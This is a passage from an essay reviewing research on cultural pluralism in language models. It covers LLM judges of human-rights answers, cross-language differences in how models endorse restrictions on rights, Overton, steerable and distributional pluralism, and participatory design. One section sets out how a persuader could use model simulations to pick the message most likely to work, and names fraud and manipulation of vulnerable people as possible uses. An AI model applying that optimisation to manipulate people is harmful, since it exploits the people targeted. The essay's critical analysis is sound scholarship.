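The scoring is doubtful too. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so three of the five models helped score their own answers. Zhou and colleagues report that the judges correctly scored about 91% of a sample of 150 answers. But if only about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never flagged one would be right about 86% of the time. An error rate of 9% is also large compared with gaps of 2 to 4 points.

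Some of the answers counted as violations are not violations. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a breach of political rights. The answer describes a practice, accurately in some countries, and a model that denied the abuse would have scored better. Other examples are more troubling, such as Llama 3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Even so, expressing a discriminatory opinion is different from depriving someone of a right.

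The survey data are stronger evidence for this than the comparison of models. People in less WEIRD countries more often gave the answers that the judges flagged, so a model trained to reproduce their opinions would presumably give those answers more often too.

If rights limit how far a model should match its users' culture, that limit also has to hold in every language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in eight languages on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. Another model scored the replies from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models scored higher in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation of the scenarios may explain part of this, and the study did not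 compare the scores with public opinion in India or China. A Hindi speaker may therefore get a weaker defence of her rights and an answer that still doesn't match her culture.

One suggested remedy is to write the limits down. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law. Some of Pourdavood's results are awkward for this approach. On 31 of 47 survey questions, Claude's answers lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because any person who answers 10 is also above every national average. Pourdavood also had no version of Claude trained without a constitution for comparison, so he could not show that the constitution caused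 these answers.

Still, a model that uses human rights as a limit on matching its users' culture needn't give an opinion on everything. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free consent of both spouses to a marriage, but it doesn't address whether parents should suggest the match. A model could treat consent as required and leave the parents' role to the user.

### Three kinds of pluralism and one proposal

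Suppose a 26-year-old woman asks a model whether she should marry a man her parents have found for her. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could respect the variety of human values, and each leads to a very different reply.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. It is named after the "Overton window", the political term for the range of acceptable views. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial share of people would agree with it. Developers may add other restrictions, such as safety. The reply to the woman might include accepting if she likes him, asking for several more meetings first, or declining and telling her parents what she is looking for. It would leave out the view that her consent doesn't matter, however many people hold it.

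Somebody has to draw that boundary, and drawing it too widely produces false balance. A list of options may also be little help to someone who has already thought of them all. But such a model is feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to answer this way, without the group of models that an earlier system needed.

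A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. If the woman writes that her faith and her parents' wishes matter a great deal to her, the reply starts from there. It wouldn't assume that love must come before marriage. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) warned that emphasizing this could impose Western beliefs. The result depends heavily on who chooses the perspective. She can specify her own, or a company can choose one for her by inferring it from her surname or location. Her father could also use the feature to get help pressing her to agree.

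A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population would:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{population}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is an answer. If 70% of the population would tell her to accept, the model's answer is "accept" for about seven of every ten women who send this message and "decline" for the other three, chosen at random. A simulated survey should work this way, but it is a bizarre way to give advice.

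It is also unclear whose opinions should count. The percentages could differ between her parents' generation, women of her age and people in her city. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that opinions change over time and are shaped by inequality, so copying them can reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model repeats harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and that distributional pluralism may conflict with Overton pluralism.

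The best reply to this woman would probably combine the first two, setting out the reasonable choices and then weighing them by what she has said she cares about. It would differ from the strongly individualist advice on arranged marriage in Jeripity Venkata's audit, but it wouldn't simply take her parents' side.

### Predicting without endorsing

She might also ask what people in her town would think if she refused. "Most would probably disapprove" may be the right answer, and the model can give it without disapproving itself, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will keep smoking without recommending it. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot.

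The forecast may even help her defy local opinion, since she can prepare for the reaction. If the model refused to make a forecast because the likely answer is illiberal, she would be worse informed.

The separation is harder to maintain once a product acts on the forecast. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste in AI matchmaking, has models rate possible matches for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability from the perspective of a bride or groom. The paper cautions that these ratings are neither the model's own preferences nor evidence of what members of a caste believe. But if a matchmaking site sorted candidates by predicted social acceptance, it would be doing more than predicting, because other people's prejudice would help decide which candidates a user saw.

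### Using the forecast to persuade

A model that can predict how people will respond to a message can also help someone choose the message. If *m* is a possible message, the persuader wants

$$m^* = \arg\max_m\, P(\text{desired response} \mid \text{person},\, m)$$

which means trying many messages on the simulation and sending the one most likely to work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes an early version from 2017, in which a program simulated how a conversation might continue and picked its words to elicit a particular response. A charity could use this method to raise money for vaccines, and a fraudster could use it to empty bank accounts. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) acknowledges that techniques like its own could help someone manipulate vulnerable people, especially when their vulnerabilities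 are known.

Models are already good at part of this. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Choosing between two similar slogans is harder than predicting effects across studies on many topics, but a persuader can use a model to test thousands of slogans for very little money.

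Tailoring messages to individuals has a more mixed record. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), an experiment by Salvi and colleagues found that a persuader with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of success than one without it, enough to turn an even chance into about 64%. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same research as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters when it had demographic information. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. *Sensed but Not Told* also cites large studies in which tailored messages did little better than strong generic ones.

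*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Correctly personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one experiment, but messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that tries to match a user's culture but guesses it wrongly may likewise do worse than one that doesn't guess.

These results fit the evidence that digital twins predicted individuals poorly even when they drew on hundreds of answers. For now, a message optimised for a whole population, with or without personal data, is probably the more practical danger, though better twins would change that. Anthropic's constitution suggests a useful way to tell persuasion from manipulation, which is to ask whether the persuader would be comfortable disclosing the method and whether the other person would be upset to learn of it.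 A company that sells forecasts can't apply this test unless it knows what its clients do with them.

### Asking people to take part

Mihalcea and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they summarise as AI for everyone, with everyone and by everyone. They want people from many cultures to supply data, rate answers and help decide what developers measure and build. In two datasets they recommend as examples, native speakers helped choose the concepts, images and questions. They also ask governments and charities to fund work for communities that companies consider unprofitable, and they ask developers to treat those communities as equal partners in research.

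One of their invented examples shows what local participants could add. A company launches a diagnostic app in rural Nigeria, and the app mistakes ordinary heat rashes for serious disease. Even a perfect forecast of Nigerian opinion would not have prevented this if nobody at the company had thought to ask about rashes. A local nurse on the design team might have raised the problem early. Developers choose which questions a forecast covers, and participants can tell them when those questions are the wrong ones.

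Participation is slow, and the people who take part may not be typical of their country. An engineer in Lagos is not an average Nigerian, just as the woman with the marriage proposal is not an average member of her country. Mihalcea and colleagues also argue mostly from invented cases and do not test whether a more diverse team builds a model that serves people better.

Participants may also have little power. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to review how its models should behave on questions of value. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English, although they could give their reasons in their own language. The company changed some of its rules in response and set other proposals aside, citing practical difficulties. The participants had more say than simulated respondents do, but OpenAI still decided which proposals to adopt.

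The two approaches can check each other. A good survey forecast could show that a panel of English-speaking volunteers is far more liberal than the country it comes from, and the panel could explain why people gave an answer that the forecasters misread. A community that takes part early enough can also say that it doesn't want a system built, a response that preference data seldom record. Mihalcea and colleagues point to work on when not to build a system at all.
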